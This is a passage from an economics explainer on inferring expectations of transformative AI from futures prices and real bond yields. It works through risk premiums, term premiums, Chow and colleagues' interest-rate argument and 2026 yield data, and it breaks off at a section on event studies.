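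AI's arrival could also have very different outcomes. Suppose that, among the futures in which AI arrives, half make investors rich (k = 1/3), 30% leave them poorer (k = 3) and 20% kill everyone (k = 0). The average k is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 0, or about 1.07. The price would be close to the probability of arrival, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancel. News that made mass unemployment seem more likely and riches less likely would raise the price even if nobody had changed their forecast of when AI will arrive.

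The risk premium is not a problem for small events. *Macroeconomic Derivatives*, a study of a market in which traders could bet on economic data such as monthly job growth, found little evidence that risk aversion makes prices differ from probabilities. One month's job figures barely change anyone's wealth, so k is close to one. Transformative AI would by definition change living standards a great deal, so it is about the worst case for reading a price as a probability.

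### Payoffs that nobody can spend

At extinction, k is zero, so the earlier ticket that paid out only after extinction was worthless. The same is true of a ticket that pays only in a world without scarcity, where people already have everything money could buy. The formula can't recover p in either case, because the price is zero whatever the probability.

The problem is less obvious for a contract that pays on any kind of arrival. Suppose k is 1 in every future with survivors and the price is again 10 cents. The odds of an arrival that people survive, against no arrival, are then 1 to 9, whatever traders believe about the risk of extinction. If they see no risk, the total probability of arrival is 10%. If they see a 50% chance of extinction by 2035, the other 50% splits into 5% for an arrival that people survive and 45% for no arrival, so the total probability of arrival is 55%.

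They differ in the interest that the analyst removed at the start. If investors feared a 50% chance that nobody would be alive to collect, the safe bond and the AI contract would each cost about half as much, other things equal. Dividing one price by the other cancels out the effect of this fear, which is one reason to study bonds directly.

### Hedging pressure

The premium in a futures price also depends on who needs the contract. Stiewe (2026), in *Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights*, traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1930 that when more producers want to sell forward than customers want to buy, speculators will take on the risk only for a premium. A farmer who expects wheat to sell for $6 a bushel at harvest might agree today to sell it for $5.80 then, to be certain of the price, and a speculator who buys at $5.80 earns 20 cents a bushel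 on average. Keynes called this normal backwardation. The term means that the futures price is below the expected spot price, whereas ordinary backwardation means that it is below today's spot price. Nobody can observe the expected spot price, so normal backwardation can't be checked directly.

John Hicks added in 1939 that producers usually have to commit themselves further ahead than their customers do, so forward markets tend to have too few buyers. He applied the same reasoning to loans, in an early explanation of the term premium. Borrowers want the security of a long loan and lenders want their money back soon, so borrowers have to pay extra for a long loan.

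Kiesel (2011), in *Risk Premia in Energy Markets II*, uses hedging needs to derive a range for the price of power. A producer has a lowest forward price it would accept and a retailer has a highest price it would pay. If S is the later spot price and γ is risk aversion, then with interest at zero these limits are

producer's minimum = −(1/γ) × ln E[e^(−γS)]

retailer's maximum = (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γS)].

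Suppose the producer and the retailer both expect power to cost €50 with 90% probability and €150 with 10% probability, an average of €60, and both have a γ of 0.01. The producer would accept as little as €56.50, and the retailer would pay up to €65.90. Bargaining power determines where the price settles between those limits, so the same forecast is consistent with any price in that range.

Kiesel adds that as delivery dates get further away, retailers lose interest in contracts before producers do, because power stations last for decades and retailers plan over shorter periods. Electricity contracts for the early 2030s may therefore trade below the price people expect for those years, even if contracts for next month trade above the price expected for that month.

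### The electricity model of Bessembinder and Lemmon

Bessembinder and Lemmon (2002), in *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets*, work out which side of a power market wants to hedge more. In their model, generators' costs rise steeply as they bring more expensive plants into use, while retailers buy at the spot price and sell to households at a fixed price. Both dislike risk, and there are no outside speculators.

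Payments between generators and retailers cancel out across the industry, so its total profit is what households pay minus the cost of generation. The futures premium, defined as the futures price minus the expected spot price (the risk premium of the earlier formulas with its sign reversed), is then

futures premium = −(A/N) × Cov(industry profit, spot price),

where A is the firms' risk aversion, N is the number of firms and Cov is the covariance. When demand is slightly above normal, the industry sells more power at a retail price that exceeds its cost, so profit and the spot price rise together. Firms then want protection against low demand, and they get it by selling forward, which pushes the futures price below the expected spot price. When demand is far above normal, the last plants cost more to run than households pay, and profit falls just as the spot price spikes. Retailers want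 protection against that, so they buy forward and push the futures price up.

An approximation turns this into the formula that most later studies test:

futures price = expected spot price + α × variance + β × skewness,

with α negative and β positive. Variance is the average squared distance of the spot price from its mean. Skewness here is the average cubed distance, which is large and positive when prices are usually moderate but occasionally spike.

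The made-up case below has 20 generators and 20 retailers, like the simulations in Van Koten's *Forward Premia in Electricity Markets with Fixed and Flexible Retail Rates* (2016). Households pay $40 per unit, and the spot price is $30 × (demand/100)³. Excluding fixed costs, generation then costs a quarter of the spot price times demand. With A = 0.05 and N = 40, A/N is 0.00125.

| | Calm market | Market with rare spikes |
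|---|---|---|
| Demand | 90 or 110, equally likely | 95, or 150 with 10% probability |
| Spot price | $21.87 or $39.93 | $25.72 or $101.25 |
| Industry profit | $3,108 or $3,302 | $3,189 or $2,203 |
| Expected spot price | $30.90 | $33.27 |
| Futures price | $29.81 | $41.65 |

In the calm market, the futures price is $1.09 below the expected spot price. In the other market, it is $8.38 above, so using it as a forecast would overstate the expected spot price by 25%.

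The approximate formula works well in the calm market, where it gives a discount of $1.01. With spikes, the variance term contributes −$4.50 and the skewness term +$22.80, for a premium of about $18 instead of $8.38. The sign is correct, but the premium is more than twice as large as it should be because variance and skewness poorly summarize such a lopsided set of prices.

Tests on real markets give conflicting results. Van Koten lists sixteen studies of the predictions about variance and skewness, of which six support them, four support them in part and six do not. He also simulated the model. With fixed retail prices, the case Bessembinder and Lemmon consider, the premium mostly rose with variance and fell with skewness, the opposite of what the formula implies. The predictions held when retail prices could adjust. Ullrich, in *Equilibrium forward risk premiums in electricity markets*,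 finds in a related model that the effect of variance changes sign once the expected spot price exceeds the retail price. This fits the example above, since a retailer who expects to lose money on every sale worries most about selling more.

Kloster and Benth (2026), in *Forecasting of volatility and risk premia in electricity markets*, fitted the formula to German monthly futures from 2020 to 2025, studying the gap between the premiums on daytime and round-the-clock power. Their estimate of α was positive, and they could not distinguish β from zero. When they replaced past variance with a forecast of variance, the share of the premium's movement that the formula explained rose from 24% to 47%. Traders can therefore predict next month's premium moderately well, but the theory about its sign doesn't help them much.

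The premium is also hard to measure because nobody can observe the expected spot price, as Yuan and Peña (2019) point out in *Equilibrium Forward Premium and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Markets*. Researchers who substitute the spot price that later occurred include every forecasting error in their estimate of the premium, and those who substitute a model's forecast get an estimate that depends on the model. Yuan and Peña found positive, negative and zero premiums in the literature, sometimes for the same market in different periods.

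This affects any attempt to infer AI demand from electricity futures prices. If traders expect data centres to strain the grid in 2031, they will expect a higher average price and more price spikes that year. If skewness raises the risk premium, as Bessembinder and Lemmon predict, the 2031 futures price would rise by more than the expected average price. An analyst would have to estimate the change in the premium and subtract it to recover the change in the expected price.

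### The expectations hypothesis

A bond analyst would have an easy job if the term premium never changed. This is the expectations hypothesis:

n-year yield = average one-year yield expected over the next n years + a constant.

If one-year bonds yield 3% and investors expect them to yield 5% next year, two-year bonds should yield the average, 4%, plus the constant risk premium. Any change in long yields would then reflect a change in the short-term yields investors expect. If investors came to expect high interest rates after transformative AI, long yields would rise by exactly as much as the average expected short-term yield, and an analyst would only have to subtract the constant to recover that average.

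Eugene Fama and Robert Bliss tested the hypothesis in 1987 using the forward rate, which is the rate for a future year that today's yields imply. In the example, a two-year yield of 4% and a one-year yield of 3% imply a forward rate of about 2 × 4 − 3 = 5% for the second year. Fama and Bliss regressed the change in the one-year rate over the following year on the gap between the forward rate and the current rate. If the hypothesis held, the slope would be 1. For 1964 to 1984 it was 0.09, so each percentage point of the gap predicted an actual rise of less than a tenth of a point. As in Fama and French's test of commodity futures, the rest of the gap has to be a changing premium. Forecasts did improve over horizons of several years, which Fama and Bliss attributed to interest rates returning slowly to normal.

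In *Yield Spreads and Interest Rate Movements* (1989, final version 1991), Campbell and Shiller tested the hypothesis on nearly every pair of maturities from one month to ten years, using US data from 1952 to 1987. If a ten-year bond yields more than a one-month bill, the hypothesis requires the ten-year yield to rise slightly over the month, so that a loss on the bond's price offsets its extra income. A gap of 1.2 percentage points should be followed by a rise of 0.01 points, but the yield fell by about 0.05 points on average. The slope of actual changes against predicted changes was −5.02, when it should have been 1. Of 1,000 histories they simulated with the hypothesis true, only 29 produced a slope that low.

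In the same data, short-term rates did tend to rise over the life of the long bond when long yields were well above short ones, and for the longest bonds the slope was close to 1. This long-horizon relationship is the one that matters for AI timelines. But 35 years of data contain only three and a half separate ten-year periods, and Campbell and Shiller warn that the usual statistical corrections work badly when the periods overlap so much.

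They offer two explanations for why the gap between long and short yields moved about twice as much as it should have. Risk premiums may rise when investors expect short rates to rise, or investors may have misjudged how long changes in short rates would last. If investors misjudged, the yield still reflected what they believed, even though they were wrong. A changing risk premium, however, would have distorted the yield as a measure of their beliefs, even if those beliefs were sensible.

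Later work strengthened the case against the hypothesis. Cochrane and Piazzesi, in *Bond Risk Premia* (2005), tested how well five forward rates predict the extra return from holding a two- to five-year bond for one year instead of a one-year bond. If the premium were constant, nothing should predict this extra return. Fama and Bliss had accounted for about 18% of its variation, and Cochrane and Piazzesi accounted for up to 44%. A single combination of the five rates predicted the extra return for bonds of every maturity they studied. A long yield can therefore change because the premium changes, even when investors' expectations stay the same.

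### Estimating a premium that moves

The most direct correction is to ask people what they expect. If the forward rate for some future year is 4% and forecasters in a survey expect 3%, the premium is one percentage point. *New Hope for the Expectations Hypothesis of the Term Structure* (1987) used surveys to split forward rates into an expected rate and a premium, and found that the expectations hypothesis failed in different ways at short and long maturities. The method assumes that survey respondents share the expectations of the investors who set the price.

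With AI, this assumption could remove the signal itself. Suppose bond traders have started to allow for transformative AI in the 2030s, but the economists who fill in surveys have not. The forward rate rises, the survey forecast doesn't change, and the analyst attributes the whole increase to a higher risk premium. A survey about AI timelines would be more relevant, but using one to find k is circular. If experts give a 25% probability of arrival by 2035 and the contract costs 10 cents, the analyst gets k = 1/3 only by assuming the probability that the price was supposed to reveal.

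Term-structure models use statistics instead of the survey. An analyst estimates from past data how short-term rates move, usually with some tendency to return to an average. The analyst then projects those rates forward and treats the rest of the long-term yield as the premium. Christensen and Rudebusch's four models of inflation-protected yields are of this kind. The method assumes that interest rates will keep behaving as they did in the sample.

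Suppose the short-term real rate is 1% and has always drifted back to 1%. The forward rate for ten years ahead is 3%. The model projects 1%, so it treats the other two points as a premium. But perhaps investors see a 25% chance that AI will have pushed the rate to 9% by then, and a 75% chance that it will still be 1%. Their average forecast is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3%, and the premium is zero. The model can't produce this forecast because nothing similar has happened in the period its data cover. A model can also fit yields very well and still get the premium wrong. Most models summarise the yield curve by its level, slope and curvature, but an important part of the premium that Cochrane and Piazzesi found is unrelated to any of these.

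The simplest correction is to subtract the average past premium. This assumes that the premium is constant, which the bond tests contradict, and that the historical record is long enough to measure it. Suppose the extra return on a long bond varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average over fifty years then has a standard error of 10/√50, or about 1.4 points. That is larger than the 1.3 points by which certain arrival of transformative AI in twenty-five years raised the yield in the earlier example of a 30-year bond.

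Past averages also give the wrong risk premium when investors fear or hope for something that has not happened yet. Economists call this a peso problem. In the early 1970s the forward price of the Mexican peso was below its official exchange rate for years, and Mexico finally devalued in 1976. Anyone who tested the forward price on data from before the devaluation would have found a steady bias and might have mistaken it for a risk premium, when traders were allowing for a devaluation. The same problem arose in the auction example, where gold kept ending above its futures price. If investors have been allowing for transformative AI since 2023, every year without it adds to the measured average premium, and subtracting that average removes part of the forecast.

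A longer history would help with estimating premiums for ordinary risks, but not with estimating k. Past premiums mostly reflect how much investors dislike recessions, inflation and wars. An analyst cannot learn from them whether the owners of bonds and shares will be richer or poorer after transformative AI arrives, because it has not arrived yet. The analyst therefore has to assume a value for k, preferably several, and report the resulting range of probabilities.

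Inferences from price changes depend less on that assumption. If the 2035 contract goes from 10 cents to 18 cents, the odds in the price have roughly doubled, from 1 to 9 to about 2 to 9. As long as k has stayed the same, traders' own odds have roughly doubled too, whether they started from a probability of 3.6% or 25%. But the news most likely to move the price, such as the release of a model that can do most office work, may also change how investors expect AI to affect them, and therefore change k.

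## Reading long-term real interest rates

AI might change the payoffs of copper, power and land. Inflation-protected bonds avoid this problem, so most research that infers AI timelines from market prices uses them. It remains uncertain how the discount factor would respond to the prospect of transformative AI, and how much of today's yield is unrelated to AI.

### The argument from saving

In their January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues reasoned roughly as follows:

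1. Transformative AI would either make people far richer or kill them.
2. People who expect to be rich or dead in thirty years have less reason to save for that date.
3. If people want to save less and borrow more, the real interest rate rises until lending and borrowing balance again.
4. Long-term real interest rates are low.
5. Either the people who set those rates do not expect transformative AI within the lifetime of the bonds, or they are mistaken.

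The US 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues took these yields as evidence against a high probability of transformative AI within 30 to 50 years. Their argument depends only on how much people expect to consume by the time the bond pays off and whether they expect to be alive then, so it applies whether AI progress is sudden or gradual.

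Most of the disagreement is about whether people who expect transformative AI would save less, and whether those people set bond prices. Few people dispute that long-term real interest rates were low in 2022.

### The yield formula

Take a bond that pays one unit of consumption in a year. Its price is the average discount factor, which depends on impatience, the chance that anybody is alive to collect, and the change in marginal utility. If marginal utility equals consumption to the power −γ, as before, then

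price = e^(−ρ) × e^(−δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)].

C₀ and C₁ are consumption now and in a year. ρ is the yearly rate at which impatient people discount the future, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose consumption growth, ln(C₁/C₀), follows a bell curve with mean g and variance σ². The average of e^(−γ × growth) is then e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²), a standard property of the bell curve. The real yield r is minus the logarithm of the price, so

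r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ².

Chow and colleagues give the same equation in their November 2023 paper. They include the risk of death in ρ, and 1/γ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to move consumption between dates. Without any risk, the equation reduces to r = ρ + γg, which economists call the Ramsey rule.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real yield is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the yield rises to 31%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds one percentage point, because a lender has a 1% chance of dying before a one-year loan comes due.

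Uncertainty lowers the yield because bad outcomes raise the value of a dollar by more than good outcomes reduce it. If γ is 1 and consumption is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, marginal utility will be either 0.83 or 1.25 times its present level, an average of 1.04. A safe payment is therefore worth 4% more than if consumption were sure to stay the same. In ordinary times, when growth typically varies by two percentage points a year, uncertainty lowers the yield by only 0.08 points if γ is 2. If AI made growth vary by 20 points, uncertainty would lower the yield by 8 points, enough to cancel the effect of four points of extra average growth.

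### New goods and habits

Faster growth raises the yield only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes the writer Nicholas Decker's objection that growth also brings goods nobody could buy before. People who already own several televisions have little use for another, but they might badly want money in a world where it could buy an extra fifty years of life. They would save more for that world, so interest rates could fall before artificial general intelligence arrives.

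If new goods make the marginal dollar more useful at a rate of n a year, the formula becomes r = ρ + δ + γg − n − ½γ²σ². With γ at 1 and growth at 30%, n would have to be 28% a year to keep the yield at 3%, so new goods alone would have to make a dollar about sixteen times as useful after ten years. This isn't impossible, and Chow and colleagues cite a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which new goods keep marginal utility high forever. In such a model, the prospect of riches doesn't change real yields, although the prospect of extinction still raises them. But a smaller n would only weaken the effect of growth, so new goods seem to be a reason to lower the estimated rise in yields more than to change its sign.

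A similar problem arises if people care about how much they consume compared with everyone else. If they care only about that, becoming ten times richer along with everyone else gives them no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept this, but part of the effect returns if people put any weight on their own consumption in itself. Chow and colleagues also consider households that do not look ahead at all, and find that yields can still rise as long as professional investors do look ahead.

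### Saving before a catastrophe

The claim that expecting extinction raises real interest rates can be doubted for different reasons. Few people who fear extinction borrow to spend more now, since they would have to repay the loan if it didn't happen. People who want their choices to matter may also prefer to plan for the futures in which they survive.

The formula doesn't require investors to spend much more now. An investor who sees a 1% yearly risk only has to treat a dollar due next year as worth 1% less. But many owners of long bonds may not do this. Pension funds and insurers hold them to match payments they have promised to make decades from now. In September 2026 the US Treasury offered to buy back as much as $6 billion of long-term debt and attracted too few sellers. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, speculated that the holders had matched these bonds to their liabilities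 and did not want to lose the match. An insurer in that position would keep its bonds whatever it thought of AI, so a smaller group of traders would have to do the repricing.

There is no direct evidence on extinction risk and interest rates, so Chow and colleagues look at how people respond to their own risk of death. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy there, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them the real figures. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

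These studies support the mechanism, but a person who expects to die early may still save to leave money to their children. Expecting everybody to die removes that reason, so belief in coming extinction should discourage saving more than ordinary mortality does. But a disaster that leaves survivors poor is a reason to save more, and someone worried about AI may have trouble saying which kind of disaster they fear.

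### Evidence across countries

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real yields with surveys from Consensus Economics, a firm that collects professional forecasts. The surveys cover ten-year expectations of growth and inflation in 89 countries over about 30 years. For 14 countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil and Japan, they used the yield on ten-year inflation-linked bonds as the real rate. For the wider sample, they subtracted expected inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against default.

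They then regressed the real rate on expected growth. The slope estimates γ. If it is 0.5, one extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real rate half a percentage point higher.

| | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds less expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Level of rates on level of expected growth | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Change from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
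| Change over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

Each range covers two regressions, one using expected consumption growth and one using expected total output growth. The inflation-linked samples range from about 400 observations for levels to 183 for five-year changes, and the wider samples from about 2,000 to about 900. Every slope is positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues put more trust in the regressions on changes, whose average slope is 0.53.

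Changes in expected growth never account for more than 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The regressions also can't show that growth expectations caused the movements in real rates, and a planned test using patent announcements was still unfinished in the November 2023 version. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the June 2026 revision again finds that medium-term real rates are higher where expected and actual growth are higher. Earlier studies that used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation had found a modest or negative relationship.

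The main concern with the regressions is scale. They leave out cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, and transformative AI would change it by 28 points. The exact slope matters less than one might expect, though, when the date of arrival is uncertain.

### From a timeline to a yield

Suppose that ρ is 1% and γ is 1, and that growth is 2% before transformative AI and 30% afterwards. Investors see an even chance that it arrives in year 10 and an even chance that it does not arrive within thirty years. There is no other risk. A 30-year bond that pays $1 is worth:

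- e^(−0.03 × 30) = $0.407 if AI does not arrive
- e^(−0.03 × 10 − 0.31 × 20) = $0.0015 if it does.

The price is the average, about $0.204, and the yield is −ln(0.204)/30, or 5.3%. With no prospect of AI, the yield would be 3%, and if AI were certain to arrive in year 10, it would be 21.7%. An even chance of arrival in year 10 raises the yield only about an eighth as much as certainty would.

This happens because a bond's yield depends on its price, which averages the bond's value across possible futures. Nearly all of that value comes from the future without AI, where the payment is still useful. Once the payment is almost worthless in the future with AI, faster growth there can't lower the price much further. With a γ of 0.53, the average slope from the cross-country regressions, the same timeline raises the yield by 2.1 percentage points instead of 2.3.

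The same reasoning gives a ceiling. Let p be the probability that AI arrives before the bond pays off in h years. At worst, the payment is worth nothing in the futures where it arrives, so

price with AI ≥ (1 − p) × price without AI.

Taking logarithms and dividing by h gives

rise in yield ≤ −ln(1 − p)/h.

A 20% chance of arrival can add at most 2.2 percentage points to a 10-year yield and 0.74 points to a 30-year yield. Extinction reaches the ceiling exactly, and growth of 30% comes close if it starts early enough. The formula also works in reverse. If AI has added x to the yield, with x written as a decimal, investors must believe that

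p ≥ 1 − e^(−hx).

One extra point on a 10-year bond requires a probability of at least 9.5%. On a 30-year bond it requires at least 26%.

A single yield cannot show when transformative AI will arrive, but comparing yields at several maturities can help. The table uses the same growth rates and gives the yields for three timelines.

| Timeline | 10-year yield | 20-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
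| 20% chance, in year 5 | 4.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 50% chance, in year 10 | 3.0% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| 50% chance, in year 20 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.1% |

The last two rows have almost the same 30-year yield but very different 20-year yields, because arrival is ten years apart. If arrival is likely in year 10, the forward rate is 9.3% for years 10 to 20 and falls back to 3.6% for the following decade. A hump in forward real rates would therefore mark the years in which investors thought AI was most likely to arrive. If they saw the same small chance every year, rates would be higher at every maturity, without a hump.

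An ordinary estimate of the term premium could also be badly misleading in this example. With an even chance of arrival in year 10, investors expect short-term rates to average 12.3% over thirty years, while the bond yields 5.3%. An analyst who knew both numbers and defined the term premium as the yield minus the expected average would get −7 percentage points.

### If the buyers of bonds lose out

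The ceiling has no matching floor. Let k again be the value of a dollar if AI has arrived divided by its value if it has not. Then

change in yield = −ln(1 − p + p × k)/h.

The yield is at its ceiling when k is 0, and AI has no effect on it when k is 1. If k is 3 because bond buyers expect AI to make them poorer, a 20% chance of arrival lowers the 10-year yield by 3.4 percentage points. The earlier mixture of riches, losses and extinction had an average k of about 1.07, so the same chance would lower the yield by only 0.1 points. Investors could therefore take transformative AI very seriously with almost no effect on bond yields.

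A lot therefore depends on who sets bond prices. In Caleb Maresca's model where the riskless rate falls to near zero, the equity premium (the extra return on shares over safe bonds) rises from 6% to more than 20%, according to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution. Yields fall only modestly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI quickly. Maresca concludes that people should be careful about inferring AI expectations from long-term yields.

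Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that wealthy people influence asset prices more, so if a small elite expects to become very rich, its reluctance to save should dominate. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. In one standard model with risks that people can't insure against, the fear of personal misfortune lowers the real rate, but an extra percentage point of growth still raises it by the same amount as in the Ramsey rule.

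That defence works only if the people getting rich are also the ones who set the price of safe bonds. Another complication is that rich people may save a larger share of each extra dollar. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by Ricardo Caballero in which an AI boom enriches households that do this, and their savings push interest rates down without anyone having to become poorer.

### Competition for wealth

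*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an earlier paper by Caleb Maresca, implies the opposite. Its model assumes that AI takes over all human labour on arrival and that households receive the income from this labour according to their wealth at that moment. A parameter λ controls how much wealth matters. At λ = 0, every household gets an equal share, as if each received an AI worker to replace its own wages. At λ = 1, a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more AI labour.

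Wealth then buys a bigger share of the future as well as consumption. Every household saves more to get ahead, but because they all start out identical and do the same, nobody gains. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

The calibration uses γ of 1 and growth in productivity of 1.8% before arrival and 30% after. For the timeline, Maresca fits smooth curves to Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and to those on Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines users' predictions. The rates in the first year are:

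| Timeline | λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |

Strengthening competition by raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only about two more percentage points to the one-year rate on the Metaculus timeline, bringing it to 18.51%.

A one-year rate of 16% is above the ceiling, since neither timeline gives anything close to a 12% chance of arrival in the first year. The rate can be this high because the ceiling holds consumption without AI fixed, and in this model that consumption changes. Households save about 80% of output at first, so they consume very little, expect to consume much more later, and would need a very high interest rate to lend out more. Saving on this scale would be noticeable without looking at bond yields. Maresca admits that such savings rates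 are extreme and expects borrowing limits and ordinary human behaviour to moderate them.

The result also depends on the model's assumption that only physical capital, not bonds, counts towards a saver's share of AI labour. Savers therefore accept a lower return on capital and demand a high interest rate to hold bonds. If Treasury bonds counted too, they would have the same strategic value as capital, and the gap between the two returns would disappear. Interest rates could then fall as everyone saved. Competition for wealth is a good reason to expect large changes in saving, but it could raise or lower Treasury yields.

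### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields are much higher than when Chow and colleagues first called them low. The 10-year TIPS yield was 2.95% in early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. The 30-year real yield touched 3.02% in August, according to Kotok, and was about 2.95% in late September. If the prospect of transformative AI explained the whole rise since 2022, investors would have had to raise their probability of its arrival within ten years by at least 13 percentage points, and within thirty years by at least 34 points.

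Yet as recently as March 2026, Basil Halperin, one of the three economists behind the original argument, discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*). Most of the increase has other possible causes.

The term premium is the obvious component to remove first. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate that, excluding this premium, the short-term real rate investors expect five to ten years ahead rose by about one point between its low in 2020 or 2021 and 2025. Surveys of forecasters and of Federal Reserve policymakers show a similar rise. But the four models differ by about a point on the level of that rate, so they must also differ by about a point on the premium. If the premium in a 10-year yield of 2.95% is between 0.5 and 1.5 points, investors expect an average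 real short rate between 1.45% and 2.45%. That whole range is below the 3% that the formula gave for a world without AI, so on those textbook values for impatience and growth, no part of the yield is left to attribute to AI.

The textbook values may be wrong, since real yields were far below 3% for most of the past two decades. The answer therefore depends on what yields would be today if nobody expected transformative AI. The table uses current yields of 2.95% and 3.0% and shows the smallest probability of arrival that could explain their excess over that level.

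| Yield without AI, term premium included | Arrival within 10 years | Arrival within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 4% | 14% |
| 2.0% | 9% | 26% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 36% |

The 10-year and 30-year yields are close, which suggests that investors don't see an even chance of arrival in about ten years. If they did, the 30-year yield would be well above the 10-year yield. Investors could still expect a steady chance of 1% or 2% a year, which would raise both yields equally. This comparison assumes that the term premium doesn't shrink at longer maturities, but it might if pension funds are eager to buy the longest bonds.

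Small movements in real yields deserve little attention. The 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). Attributing that rise to AI would mean believing that investors had raised the probability of transformative AI arriving within ten years by about three percentage points in ten days.

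#### Deficits

Governments that borrow more have to attract more lenders, which can raise interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a 2009 estimate by Thomas Laubach that each extra percentage point in the projected ratio of the deficit to national output raises long-term real rates by about 0.25 percentage points. By that estimate, a two-point increase in the projected deficit ratio would add half a point to real rates, the difference between adjacent rows in the table.

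Their own study suggests that budget news played a smaller role. They collected 52 dates between 2020 and September 2025 with important news about the US budget, from cost estimates of pandemic relief to the passage of the 2025 tax law, and added up the changes in expected real rates during the three days around each. Budget news accounted for about 20% of the rise, and they consider this closer to an upper limit because they chose the dates generously. Yields fell around AI model releases, and changes around Federal Reserve meetings did not explain the rise either. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Investors may absorb budget news slowly, in which case three-day windows would miss much of its effect.

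AI could also affect the term premium. The bond manager PIMCO argues that faster productivity growth would enlarge the tax base, improve the government's finances and reduce the premium. If investors already expect this, the premium is lower than it would otherwise be, and an analyst who subtracts it from the yield discards some information about what investors expect from AI.

#### Inflation risk

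Inflation-protected bonds remove most of the uncertainty about consumer prices. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the rise in 10-year Treasury yields after February 2026 was mostly a rise in real yields. In early December, the ordinary 10-year yield was 5.07% and the real yield was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The gap, which pays investors for expected inflation and the risk around it, was only about 2.2 percentage points.

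Inflation still matters indirectly, because real short-term rates rise temporarily if the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to fight it. A two-point increase lasting three years adds 0.6 points to the 10-year real yield, but only 0.2 points to the 30-year yield. With two-year Treasuries at 4.86% and an oil shock from the war with Iran still recent, higher short-term rates probably account for some of the 10-year yield. The 30-year yield is therefore the better measure, even though it needs a larger correction for the term premium.

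Deflation creates the opposite problem. The government repays at least the original face value of an inflation-protected bond, even if prices have fallen. Investors who thought AI would make most goods much cheaper would pay extra for this guarantee, which would make the quoted real yield too low.

#### Borrowing for data centres

AI companies have become large borrowers. Asia Business Daily, in *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*, reported that big technology firms had issued more than $300 billion of bonds, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compared the effect to an increase of over 10% in the supply of long-term Treasuries. According to a Reuters column, AI investment, which Goldman Sachs estimates at $7.6 trillion over five years, may be a bigger influence on bonds than the oil shock.

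Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the long-run real interest rate because firms will invest more and households that expect higher wages will save less. Christensen and Rudebusch contrast this with Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's view that AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates for some time.

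Barr's two reasons have different implications for timelines. Households that save less because they expect to be rich are doing what Chow and colleagues describe. Firms that borrow to build data centres may expect only a good return on them, and their borrowing would raise yields even if AI turned out to be no more important than the railways. Their effect on yields should also fade when construction slows, whereas the effect of lower saving should last until transformative AI arrives or people stop expecting it. In 2026 both would raise the yield on the same bond, so the yield alone would not distinguish them.

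## Measuring how bond yields move on AI news

The level of a real yield depends on deficits, inflation, pension fund demand and much else besides AI. Most of these other factors don't change on the day OpenAI releases a model. An event study compares price changes around dated news with price changes on other dates, so the analyst doesn't have to know what yields would be in a world without AI. But it only measures how beliefs changed around those dates, and a small change is compatible with almost any earlier belief about when transformative AI will arrive.

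If investors reason as Chow and colleagues expect, yields should rise when AI seems closer, but the best-known study of this kind, by Andrews and Farboodi, found that they fell. The July 2026 version of the paper illustrates nearly every difficulty of the method.

### Choosing the dates

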